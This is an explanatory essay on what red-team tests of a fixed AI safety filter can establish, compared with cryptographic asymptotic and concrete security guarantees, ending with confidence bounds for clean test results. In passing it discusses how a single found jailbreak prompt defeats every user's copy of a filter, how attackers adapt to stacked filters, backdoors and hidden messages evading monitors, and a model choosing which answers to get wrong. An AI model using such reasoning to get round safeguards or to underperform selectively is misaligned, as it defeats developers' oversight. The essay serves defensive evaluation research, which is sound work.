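# What red-team tests of a fixed safety measure can establish, compared with asymptotic security guarantees

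## What do an asymptotic guarantee and a red-team evaluation each claim?

A safety measure is anything developers add to an AI system to prevent harmful behaviour, such as a filter that screens requests before the model answers them, extra training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, or a procedure for overseeing the model's work. People will try to get round any of these measures, so a developer who relies on one needs evidence that it holds up under attack.

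An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem that no attacker with limited computing power succeeds once some size or resource is large enough. Such theorems come from cryptography, the study of ciphers and other systems that must withstand an adversary. AI developers mostly rely on tests instead. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try, within a stated budget, to make one particular system fail, and the evaluators count how often they succeed.

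### The security game

Asymptotic guarantees and red-team evaluations both concern a contest between an attacker and a defence. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004), a tutorial on cryptographic security proofs, describes such a contest as a game between an attacker and a "challenger", who represents the honest side and follows fixed rules. Both may make random choices, so each event in the game has a probability. The security definition specifies which event counts as a win for the attacker and sets a target probability, usually the chance of winning without breaking anything. The attacker's advantage is the absolute difference between its actual probability of winning and that target.

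In the standard game for public-key encryption, the challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker chooses any two messages. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker must then say which message was encrypted. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is measured from 1/2. An attacker who is right 53% of the time has an advantage of 0.03.

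A filtered language model fits the same scheme. The attacker sends requests, the challenger is the model together with its filter, and the attacker wins if the model produces, say, working instructions for a weapon. An attacker who does nothing never wins, so the target is 0 and the advantage is the probability of success. Whether the attacker has won can be disputed, unlike in the encryption game, where the winning condition is a comparison of two bits, because a person or a program has to judge whether a page of text amounts to harmful instructions.

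### Security parameters, polynomial time and negligible chances

An attacker with unlimited time can defeat most practical ciphers by trying every key. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 2* of the notes for an MIT cryptography course, recalls Claude Shannon's theorem that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the key must grow with the total amount sent. She then shows that limiting the attacker's time is not enough to avoid this requirement, because even an attacker with little time can try one random key and gain an advantage of the order of 2⁻ⁿ against an n-bit key. A usable definition of security must therefore both limit the attacker's computing time and tolerate a tiny advantage.

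Both concessions depend on a number n, the security parameter, which is often the key length in bits. A 10-bit key has 1,024 possible values, and a 20-bit key has about a million. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, compare the parameter to a dial. Turning it up makes the cipher resistant to stronger attackers, but it also makes keys longer and encryption slower. In the theory, a cipher is a family of systems, one for each n, and whoever deploys it chooses one value of n.

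An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. Increasing n from 20 to 40 raises the work of an n³-step algorithm from 8,000 steps to 64,000, but it raises the work of trying every key, which takes 2ⁿ steps, from about a million steps to about a trillion. By convention, polynomial time counts as efficient and anything slower does not, and a bounded adversary in this theory is usually one that runs in polynomial time. Honest users' algorithms must run within one fixed polynomial, perhaps n², while the attacker may use any polynomial. Kalai admits that this notion of "feasible" is far from what is feasible in reality. Boneh and Shoup put a rough upper limit on a determined, well-funded attacker of 10,000 computers running for ten years.

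The tolerated advantage must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Formally, a function f is negligible if for every polynomial p there is a size N such that f(n) < 1/p(n) for all n ≥ N. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. For example, it is below 1/n⁵ for all n ≥ 23 (at n = 23, 2ⁿ is 8,388,608 and n⁵ is 6,436,343). The function 1/n² is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/n³.

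A success rate of 1/n² is not negligible, even though it is only one in a million at n = 1,000, because an attacker who tries n² times, still in polynomial time, can expect about one success. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as "Negligible" Success Probability?*, from a textbook by Mike Rosulek, gives this as the reason for the definition. If an attack's chance of success is negligible, repeating it any polynomial number of times leaves the total chance negligible too. The definition concerns only how fast the function shrinks as n grows. Boneh and Shoup list 1/n¹⁰⁰ among the functions that are not negligible, although its value at n = 2 is already below 10⁻³⁰.

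Theorems of this kind nearly always rest on an assumption. Kalai points out that computationally secure encryption with short keys cannot exist if P = NP, that is, if computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Nobody has ruled that out, so cryptographers assume that a particular problem is hard and give a reduction, a proof that any successful attack could be used to solve that problem.

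Shoup's proof for the ElGamal cipher shows how a reduction works. ElGamal hides a message by multiplying it by a mask that the holder of the secret key can recompute. Shoup compares the real game with an altered one in which the challenger uses a random mask. In the altered game the ciphertext carries no information about the coin toss, so every attacker wins exactly half the time. If some attacker does better in the real game, a second program can run that attacker on masks that may be real or random, and tell which they are by how often the attacker wins. The attacker's advantage equals the second program's advantage at telling the masks apart, a task known as the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. If no efficient program can do that, no efficient attacker can break the cipher in this game.

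### The parts of a red-team evaluation

A red-team evaluation tests one fixed measure against the attackers who took part, whereas an asymptotic guarantee covers a family of systems and all efficient attackers. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, advises developers to start by writing down what a measure must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and what they are assuming. It treats red-teaming as one of several sources of evidence, alongside runs on fixed datasets and automated attacks.

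The result of a red-team test depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking and what they want) and how the evaluators sample (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Changing any of the last four changes the result, even if the model stays the same.

A test by the AI company Anthropic includes most of these parts. The company was testing prototype filters against universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's description, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in 2025, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind these filters. They could use any technique they liked, and the reward was up to $15,000. Each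 participant received ten forbidden queries, and an attack counted as a success only if the model gave a detailed answer to all ten.

A red-team result applies to the version tested. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The company then built an updated version that refused far fewer harmless requests, and the evidence that it was similarly robust came from synthetic evaluations, not from the human attacks on the prototype.

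Hours are also a measure of budget, but an attack success rate requires a count of trials, meaning independent attempts. If a program sends prompts from a fixed list, each prompt can be a trial, provided the prompts are not variants of one another. An adaptive attacker, however, designs attacks for the measure being tested and changes them in response to the results. Under Kaur's rule, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Anthropic's exercise might therefore count as 183 trials if each participant ran a single campaign and shared nothing with the others, but the total hours don't show whether they did.

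Even a published count can be hard to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, 1,640 responses in all. For four of the prompts, about 1.2%, at least one response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from these figures.

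The remaining part is the scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criterion evaluators care about, such as what a panel of experts would call a policy violation, from the judge they use in its place. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a few lines of code that search for a phrase, and it is often a poor substitute for the criterion. The paper also treats the system's settings as part of what evaluators test, including the hidden instructions the developer places before the user's request and how random the model's word choice is.

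If attackers succeed k times in N trials, the attack success rate is k/N, which accurately describes what happened in those trials. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that people tend to infer more than this without noticing. Suppose one attack method scores 0.65 on a model and another scores 0.40. The first did better in that experiment, but calling it the better method means treating both figures as estimates of underlying probabilities. Each probability is defined by a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals and a set of conditions on the attacker. If those definitions differ between the two figures, the comparison means little, however many trials were run.

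### The two claims side by side

| | Asymptotic guarantee in cryptography | Red-team evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | every attacker that runs in time polynomial in n | those who took part, with the budget they had |
| System | a family, with one member for each n | one version, at the size and settings in use |
| Winning | an event in a mathematically defined game | whatever the judge marks as a success |
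| Result | the advantage is negligible in n | k successes in N trials |
| Basis | a proof, usually from a hardness assumption | a record of what happened |

Under an asymptotic guarantee, for every efficient attacker and every polynomial p, there is a size beyond which the attacker's advantage stays below 1/p(n). The attacker's success is then called negligible, a term that describes the whole curve of success against n. A red-team evaluation measures how often particular attackers succeed at one particular size, and its result is k successes in N trials.

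An asymptotic security theorem guarantees a sufficient key length for each efficient attacker, which is weaker than guaranteeing one length that stops them all. Suppose attackers guess keys of n bits. One who makes n⁵ guesses can try every 22-bit key but not every 23-bit key. With n¹⁰ guesses, the longest key length at which an attacker can try every key is 58 bits, and with n⁴² guesses, an example from Rosulek's text, it is 355 bits. All three attackers count as efficient and all three eventually fail as n grows, but for any given length, some polynomial number of guesses covers every key. *A note on negligible functions* (Bellare, 1997) shows that one can still speak, roughly, of a scheme having a single security level across all its attackers, but that level is also a function of n. A concrete bound specifies a key length, an amount of work and a maximum chance of success, and it takes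 a more careful proof.

Red-team test results report how specific attackers fared, not how every possible attacker would fare. We can use those results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the long-run failure rate for the same kind of attack. Conclusions about other kinds of attacker need a separate justification.

### Two uses of "asymptotic guarantee"

Writers on AI safety have borrowed the phrase for a rather different kind of claim. In 2025 the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it would look for "asymptotic guarantees" about AI systems, meaning proofs that a training process will produce a system that meets some specification if it gets enough resources. These resources include the quality of human data, training time and the capacity of the neural network. The team's first specification is honesty, and the process is debate, a training game in which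 honest answers are meant to be the winning strategy. The team wants theorems because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence, while full formal verification may be too hard.

In cryptography, attacks get harder as the security parameter grows, even though the attacker is also allowed more time, and the chance of failure shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In the Institute's use, the growing resources go into training. The model itself is the party that might cheat, so there need not be an outside attacker. The chance of failure also need not approach zero. The team expects learning theory to provide a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions may get a thousand wrong. Standard theory assumes those failures are randomly scattered, but the team worries that a sufficiently advanced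 model could choose which questions to get wrong.

Such a proof also does not show whether real training reaches the point it describes. The team plans to provide separate evidence that it does, and regards the guarantee as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In 2025 the team said it was far from being able to build a safety case this way.

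*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a programme document from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also uses "asymptotic" in this sense. It extends one line of funded work beyond sound bounds to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they incorporate adversarial training. "Merely" is fair because, in both uses, the guarantee begins to hold once some quantity is large enough, and how large it must be is a separate question.

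### A running example

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a language model. The filter blocks requests that it classifies as attempts to obtain harmful instructions. The developer freezes the model, the filter and all their settings, then hires a red team, which makes 3,000 attempts to get such instructions from the system (the 3,000 in Anthropic's exercise were hours, not attempts). Nothing carries over from one attempt to another, so the attempts count as independent trials. A judge marks an attempt as a success if the system returns the instructions. None succeeds, so N is 3,000, k is 0 and the attack success rate is zero.

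## What does an asymptotic guarantee say about one model of fixed size?

An asymptotic guarantee alone gives no information about a model of any particular size. Each of its bounds on an attacker's success holds only from some size N onwards, and the theorem doesn't have to specify N.

A badly designed cipher might discard 200 bits of its n-bit key and encrypt with the rest. An attacker who makes one random guess at the remaining bits succeeds with probability min(1, 2^(200−n)). This probability is negligible as a function of n; for example, it is below 1/n⁵ for all n ≥ 240. At n = 128 it equals 1, because there is no key left to guess. The 128-bit version therefore provides no secrecy, even if the cipher has a valid asymptotic security proof.

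Any encryption scheme with an asymptotic security proof would remain asymptotically secure if it were changed to send messages unencrypted whenever n is below a million. Asymptotic security depends only on how the scheme behaves for sufficiently large n, and this change affects only finitely many values of n.

### Rankings that reverse at practical sizes

Nobody would design such a cipher, but a similar gap can occur when the number of steps an attack takes grows at an ordinary rate. Suppose the best attack on one scheme takes n¹² steps and the best attack on another takes 2^(n/50) steps. Under the asymptotic definition, the first scheme is broken because n¹² is a polynomial, and the second is secure because 2^(n/50) eventually outgrows every polynomial.

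At n = 1,000, the attack on the "broken" scheme takes 10³⁶ steps. Boneh and Shoup's well-funded attacker runs 10,000 computers for ten years. If each computer did a billion steps a second, they would complete about 3 × 10²¹ steps in total, and the attack needs about 300 trillion times as many. The attack on the "secure" scheme takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

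The exponential attack takes more steps than the other only from about n = 7,750, where each attack takes around 5 × 10⁴⁶ steps. So the asymptotic ranking of the two schemes is right only at sizes where nobody could carry out either attack.

A red team that breaks a system at size n = 128 shows that this version is insecure, but doesn't refute the asymptotic guarantee. Refuting it requires a single polynomial-time attacker whose advantage exceeds 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, at infinitely many sizes n. Failing to break the system at n = 128 doesn't confirm the guarantee either.

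### Concrete security

Cryptographers noticed this problem early, because people who build systems have to choose a specific security parameter. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, says that practitioners want to know how many cycles of computation a scheme can withstand and how many bits the security parameter should have, and that talk of polynomials and negligible probabilities captures this only loosely. He accepts the argument that readers can find these numbers in the proofs, but thinks it obscures how much there is to gain from better proofs. Rogaway, in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls that cryptographers used to associate security proofs with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs, and credits the approach that he and Bellare developed with changing this.

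Concrete security drops the asymptotic limit. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) defines an advantage function, which takes bounds on the attacker's resources and returns the largest advantage that any attacker within those bounds can achieve. The resources include running time, the number of messages the attacker can get encrypted, and their total length. The paper keeps these separate because legitimate samples of encrypted text are usually harder to get than computing time. It compares the older practice of asking only whether a polynomial-time reduction exists to asking only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, without asking how fast the algorithm is.

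The concrete treatment can distinguish schemes that look the same asymptotically. Bellare and colleagues analyse three standard ways of encrypting a long message with a cipher that handles only short blocks. Even if the cipher is ideal, two of the three leave the attacker a small advantage, which grows with the amount of data encrypted. The third, counter mode, leaves none, so the paper ranks it highest.

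Bellare gives a bound of this kind for the CBC MAC, a method that uses a block cipher to attach a tag to each message, so that the recipient can check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. Suppose an attacker has seen q tagged messages of at most m blocks each, and the cipher works on blocks of l bits. The attacker's chance of forging a tag for a new message is at most

ε + (3q²m² + 1)/2ˡ,

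where ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with about the same effort. Leave ε aside and take ten-block messages with a 64-bit cipher. After a million messages the second term is about 1.6 in 100,000. After a hundred million it is 16%, and after a billion it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer excludes anything. With a 128-bit cipher, the term after a billion messages is still below one in 10¹⁸. A user can read off from the formula when to change keys.

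An attack shows how close such a bound is to the truth. Bellare cites one by Preneel and van Oorschot that breaks the CBC MAC after about 2^(l/2) messages, or 4.3 billion for a 64-bit cipher. For ten-block messages, the bound stops guaranteeing any security at about 250 million, roughly 17 times fewer than the attack needs. Bellare sees attacks as measuring how insecure a scheme is and proofs as measuring how secure it is, and considers the scheme fully understood when the two results match.

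No proof gives the value of the remaining term, ε. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, lay out the usual argument for the CBC MAC with AES, the standard block cipher. It combines a definition of security, a theorem that the method is about as secure as AES, and a conjecture that AES itself is secure. The conjecture rests on the failure of many skilled people to find a good attack. The definition, theorem and conjecture together give a statement such as "an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ message blocks succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁰".

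Bernstein and Lange argue that the theorem is more useful than a conjecture that the whole method is secure, because cryptanalysts have time to study AES intensively but not the hundreds of protocols that people build from it. The theorem lets all those protocols rely on the same years of failed attacks on AES. So even the best concrete guarantee in everyday use depends on something like a red-team result, though the test was unusually long and its target unusually simple.

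### Loose reductions

When a security statement contains numbers, it matters how much of the attacker's success probability the reduction loses. Suppose that nobody with a certain amount of computing power can solve some hard problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰. In a security proof for a signature scheme, the reduction might have to guess in advance which of 2³⁰ messages (about a billion) the attacker will forge a signature on. A wrong guess makes the forgery useless for solving the problem, so the reduction succeeds with only 1/2³⁰ of the attacker's probability. The proof therefore shows only that the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰. To guarantee 2⁻⁸⁰ for the scheme, the designer needs a problem that attackers solve with probability at most 2⁻¹¹⁰, which usually means longer keys and slower software.

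Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses little and loose if it loses a lot. Any loss that is polynomial in n makes no difference to an asymptotic theorem, because a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible. But at a fixed size, the loss can make the bound useless. At n = 1,000, a loss of n¹⁰ is a factor of 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰. Multiplying 2⁻⁸⁰ by that factor gives a bound of about a million on a probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway.

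The loss can also be in time. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård considers a reduction that turns an attack taking time T into a solution of the hard problem taking time T². If the problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, we can conclude only that the attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. A computer doing a billion steps a second would complete that many in under 20 minutes.

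Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long criticized how cryptographers use such proofs, starting with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they list large tightness gaps among the ways a correct proof can mislead, because the resulting guarantee may be meaningless at practical sizes. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues complain in *Another look at tightness II* (2017) that leading researchers often don't take such gaps seriously, even for protocols of practical importance.

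Looseness in a proof sometimes reflects a real weakness in the scheme. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012), in *Another look at tightness*, examine message authentication with many users and find that parameters chosen without allowing for the proof's loss give less security than they should. For example, suppose about a million (2²⁰) users with 80-bit keys all tag the same message. An attacker can try keys one after another and compare each resulting tag with the whole list. A match with some user should turn up after about 2⁶⁰ tries instead of 2⁸⁰. The number of tries falls by a factor equal to the number of users, so a proof that loses the same factor would have allowed for this attack.

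Damgård concedes that a loose reduction doesn't help in choosing key sizes, but argues that it's still worth having because it shows that the design contains no shortcut around the hard problem. In his experience, design errors are usually such shortcuts. His example is Bleichenbacher's attack on an older standard for encryption with RSA, the best-known public-key system. The attack bypassed the RSA problem and doesn't help solve it. A reduction from the RSA problem to that standard, however loose, would have ruled out any such attack. He adds that a loose reduction doesn't prove that longer keys are necessary, since there may be a tighter proof that nobody has found yet.

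Koblitz and Menezes concede part of this in their 2019 survey, writing that proofs rule out certain categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. The disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests, and a numerical example of Damgård's point shows what remains of it. With the T² reduction and a problem that takes 2⁸⁰ steps, a shortcut taking 2²⁰ steps is impossible, because it would solve the problem in 2⁴⁰. A shortcut taking 2⁴⁵ steps is consistent with the proof and feasible to run. So at a fixed size, a loose reduction excludes the fastest shortcuts but not those in a middle range of running times, here between 2⁴⁰ and 2⁸⁰ steps.

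Even a tight bound at the right size covers only the system described in the proof. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key and then each display a six-digit number for their owner to compare. Yehuda Lindell published a security proof in 2009, and nine years later Biham and Neumann broke every implementation. The proof assumed that the devices computed the six digits from both coordinates of each point they exchanged, but the real protocol used only one. An attacker could replace the other coordinate with zero, pass the comparison, and know the shared key a quarter of the time.

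### The fixed-function problem

Concrete bounds avoid the problem of unknown N, but they have another problem, which is clearest with hash functions. A hash function such as SHA-512 turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, here 512 bits. Software relies on nobody being able to find a collision, a pair of different messages with the same hash.

Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007) starts from the fact that hash collisions must exist. There are more strings of up to 512 bits than there are possible hashes, so at least two of those strings have the same hash. A very short program that prints those two strings therefore exists too, and it runs almost instantly and never fails. If "secure" means that no efficient program outputs a collision, then no fixed hash function is secure.

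According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, people who call SHA-512 collision resistant mean that "no human being knows the algorithm" for producing a collision. Printing a known collision takes almost no computation, so any useful bound has to be on the computation needed to find one, which may be enormous.

Theorists have usually avoided this problem by studying a family of hash functions, with a public key that selects one at random. The attacker's program must be fixed before the key is chosen, and a short program can't contain a collision for every key. Rogaway finds this unsatisfying as an account of real hash functions, because the US standards body NIST published a single function, SHA-1, and never indicated that it had chosen it at random.

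Another approach is to let the output length n grow and allow only attackers that use a single program for all n. Such a program can store collisions for any finite list of lengths, such as 160 and 512 bits, but not for every length. Collision resistance then becomes a meaningful asymptotic property. But a hash function can have this property even when a two-line attack exists at the length in use, so the difficulty from the start of this section remains.

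Rogaway's solution is to change what the theorems claim. Most signature schemes, for example, hash a message and then sign the hash. The usual theorem would state that if an efficient forger exists, then so does an efficient program that either finds a collision or breaks the inner scheme that signs the hash. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because an efficient program that prints a collision exists whether or not a forger does. Rogaway therefore spells out how to turn a forger into such a program. The program runs the forger, records the messages the forger asks to have signed, and compares their hashes with the hash of the message whose signature is forged. If one matches, the two messages are a collision. If none matches, the forger has produced a valid signature on a new hash, which breaks the inner scheme. Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore find a collision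 or break the inner scheme today, with only slightly more work.

This theorem holds at a single size and needs no definition of "hard". Its stronger form applies even to attackers who can't explain their method. Rogaway allows for a forger whose brain is simply good at forging, and some human red-teamers fit that description.

Bernstein and Lange show that the problem extends beyond hash functions. Standard concrete definitions count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. One of their examples is P-256, a widely used elliptic curve on which a user's public key is a point and the secret key is the number of times one must add a fixed base point to itself to reach it. The best attack without advance preparation takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who prepares in advance starts from known multiples of the base point, follows long walks in which a fixed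 rule determines each next point from the current one, and stores where each walk ends. To recover a key, the attacker starts a new walk from a point derived from the user's public key. If the new walk reaches a point on an old one, it follows the same route from there to a stored endpoint, and the attacker can then compute the secret key with simple algebra.

With a table of about 2⁸⁶ endpoints, the second stage takes only about 2⁸⁶ steps, so under the standard definition P-256 has 86-bit security, not the 128 bits people claim for it. Building the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, as much as 2⁴² ordinary attacks. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about and that the fault lies in the definition. To repair it, they recommend measuring an attack by chip area multiplied by time, which removes the benefit of the table for P-256, and requiring that the attack be constructible.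 They advise against going back to families of growing size, partly because that gives up on defining the strength of a particular cipher such as AES.

### Hard-wired attackers against a released model

The developer in the running example has a frozen filter and model that withstood 3,000 attempts. Suppose some prompt that nobody has written yet gets past the filter and makes the model return harmful instructions. Then a program consisting of that prompt and a command to send it wins the game on its first try. The standard concrete definition takes the maximum over all programs within a time limit, so by that definition the filter has already failed, whether or not anyone ever finds the prompt. Bellare and colleagues count the length of the attacker's program as part of its running time. This adds greatly to the running time of a program that contains a table of 2⁸⁶ entries, but hardly affects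 one that contains a prompt of a few hundred words.

Unlike a hash collision, which must exist by a counting argument, a harmful prompt may not exist. None can get through a filter that blocks every request, and for some fixed networks a proof can rule out failures over a stated set of inputs. But it would be rash to assume that no harmful prompt exists for a useful chatbot that permits a huge range of inputs. The red team tried 3,000 prompts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 pieces.

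The 3,000 failures are better read as evidence of how much effort it takes to find a working prompt with the methods those attackers used. That effort is reasonable to measure, and it is also what matters for SHA-512 and P-256, where users are safe because the search would take too much computation.

An attacker on a cipher has to repeat the search for each user, because each user has a different key. A harmful prompt is more like a hash collision or the P-256 table, because it works against everyone who runs the same version. If a prompt takes 3,000 hours to find and 100,000 people then copy it from a website, the search took less than two minutes per person. An evaluation that reports how long an expert needs to break a filter therefore measures the first attacker's effort. Later attackers need almost no effort until the developer changes the filter.

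A developer could adapt the hash-function theorists' repair by drawing part of the filter at random for each user or session, after attackers have committed to their prompts, and keeping that part secret. This would help only if a prompt that defeats one version of the filter rarely defeats another. Randomising part of the filter doesn't remove a weakness that lies in the model, or in something that every version of the filter fails to recognise.

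### The missing security parameter

An asymptotic guarantee for such a system needs a security parameter n. Each value of n must define a system, and as n grows, the honest side's work must stay polynomial in n while the attacker's work grows faster than any polynomial. The obvious candidates for n are the amount of computing in the filter, the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the number of rounds of oversight.

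The filter's computing power is the easiest thing to increase. Suppose the developer runs k filters in a row, and each one stops nine attacks out of ten. If they fail independently, an attack gets through all of them with probability 10⁻ᵏ, so an attacker needs about 10ᵏ attempts. That number grows exponentially with k, just as it does with the length of a cryptographic key. But if one attack in a thousand gets past every filter for the same reason, the failures aren't independent, and the attacker needs at most about a thousand attempts no matter how large k is. Feedback can also prevent exponential growth. An attacker who can see which filter blocked a request, and can fix that problem without undoing earlier fixes, needs roughly 10 × k attempts. For six filters, that is 60 attempts instead of a million.

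Model size fits the definition less well. A 256-bit cipher has the same design as a 128-bit one, but a larger language model is usually trained on different data and in a different way, so "the same safety measure at size n" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The model's abilities also change with size, including its ability to follow an attacker's disguised instructions, so a larger model could be harder or easier to attack.

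Allowing longer prompts can help an attacker, and it can't make the best attack less successful if nothing else in the system changes, because the system still accepts every shorter prompt. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, as the number of possible keys does, but this growth doesn't protect a model in the same way. Someone guessing a key must find one particular string, while someone attacking a model can use any prompt that works.

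Rounds of oversight come closest to the cryptographic pattern. In the interactive proofs of complexity theory, a cheater with an even chance of passing each of n independent checks passes them all with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a trillion for n = 40. These checks follow exact rules and use fresh random choices. But when the same person or model judges every round of an AI's work, a misunderstanding in the first round can persist through the later ones, so the rounds may not be independent.

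So whether the work an attack requires grows faster than any polynomial is a separate question for each candidate, and an answer would need a proof that accounts for shared blind spots and for attackers who learn. The state of the theory suggests that such a proof would be hard to find at present. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two relevant open problems. One is when it is possible at all to defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The other is whether theorists can develop suitable bounds for existing countermeasures to hidden messages, such as monitoring or paraphrasing a model's output. Cryptographic hardness can also help attackers. AISI cites work that uses it to make backdoors undetectable, and there a larger n would protect whoever planted the backdoor.

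A security claim doesn't strictly need a growing parameter. AES-128 has a single key length, and people rely on it because of a concrete conjecture and years of failed attacks. A developer could try to make a similar conjecture that any attacker with at most q queries and t steps of computing succeeds against a filter with probability at most ε. For AES, the user's random key prevents the attacker from starting out with the answer. A fixed filter has no such key, so the conjecture must also assume that the attacker doesn't already know a working prompt. Rogaway thought mathematics could not directly capture this kind of statement about what people know.

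## How low a failure rate can a clean red-team result establish?

None of the 3,000 attempts in the running example got past the filter, but the filter may still fail sometimes. If such attempts succeed once in 10,000 in the long run, the chance that none of 3,000 succeeds is about 74%. If they succeed once in 100, that chance is less than one in 10 trillion. A clean result therefore rules out high failure rates but not low ones.

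### The zero-failure bound

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls as p rises. The usual upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For N = 3,000 the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. The bound is always close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it again for surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of endoscopic operations.

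A filter with a 0.1% failure rate lets through about 10,000 of every ten million similar attempts. The clean test result is consistent with that many failures and also with none.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean result would turn up less than one time in twenty. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what one believed before the test. Raising the confidence level to 99% for the same 3,000 attempts raises the bound only to 0.15%. Establishing a much lower bound takes many more attempts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the bound. Bounding the rate at one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean attempts.

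The same reasoning works when some attacks succeed. If k attacks succeed, the exact bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time. One success in 3,000 attempts raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. These bounds assume that the judge detects every success. If the judge detects only 80% of them, the 0.10% bound rises to about 0.125% (0.10% divided by 0.8). If there is a kind of success the judge never detects, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

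Kaur applies the bound to public benchmarks, which are fixed lists of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has a failure rate of at most 0.57%, at 95% confidence. A model whose true failure rate is 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts. The largest of the eight benchmarks in the review has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would have a 12.2% chance of passing them all.

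### Telling an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change a developer's mind. The answer compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is some unacceptable value p, or that it is an acceptable value rp, where r is a fraction below 1. The usual choice is r = 0.5, because safety reports often claim to have halved a harm rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

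Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^N.

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, p = 0.001 and r = 0.5, Λ is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still assign a 44% chance to the rate being the unacceptable one. With the 3,000 attempts in the running example, Λ falls to 0.22 and the chance to 18%.

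The threshold τ that Λ should reach depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and the system was as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing, the developer should release only if Λ is 0.01 or less. At p = 0.001 and r = 0.5, this takes 9,204 clean trials, about three times as many as in the running example.

When p is small, ln Λ is approximately −Np(1 − r). Set Λ equal to τ, let N be the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford, and solve for p. The result is the lowest failure rate at which a clean sheet can reach the threshold:

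p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 (a clean result only has to halve the odds), p_min is about 14 in a million. Kaur concludes that below this rate, no clean result on a feasible benchmark can certify a system, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

The work is a preprint by a single author, who calls its mathematics elementary and does not claim it is new. The formula is correct as an approximation, but its output depends heavily on the choice of r. The table keeps N at 100,000 and τ at 0.5.

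| r | Rates to tell apart | p_min, per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p and zero | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | p and a tenth of p | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | p and half of p | 14 |
| 0.9 | p and nine tenths of p | 69 |
| 0.99 | p and 99 hundredths of p | 693 |

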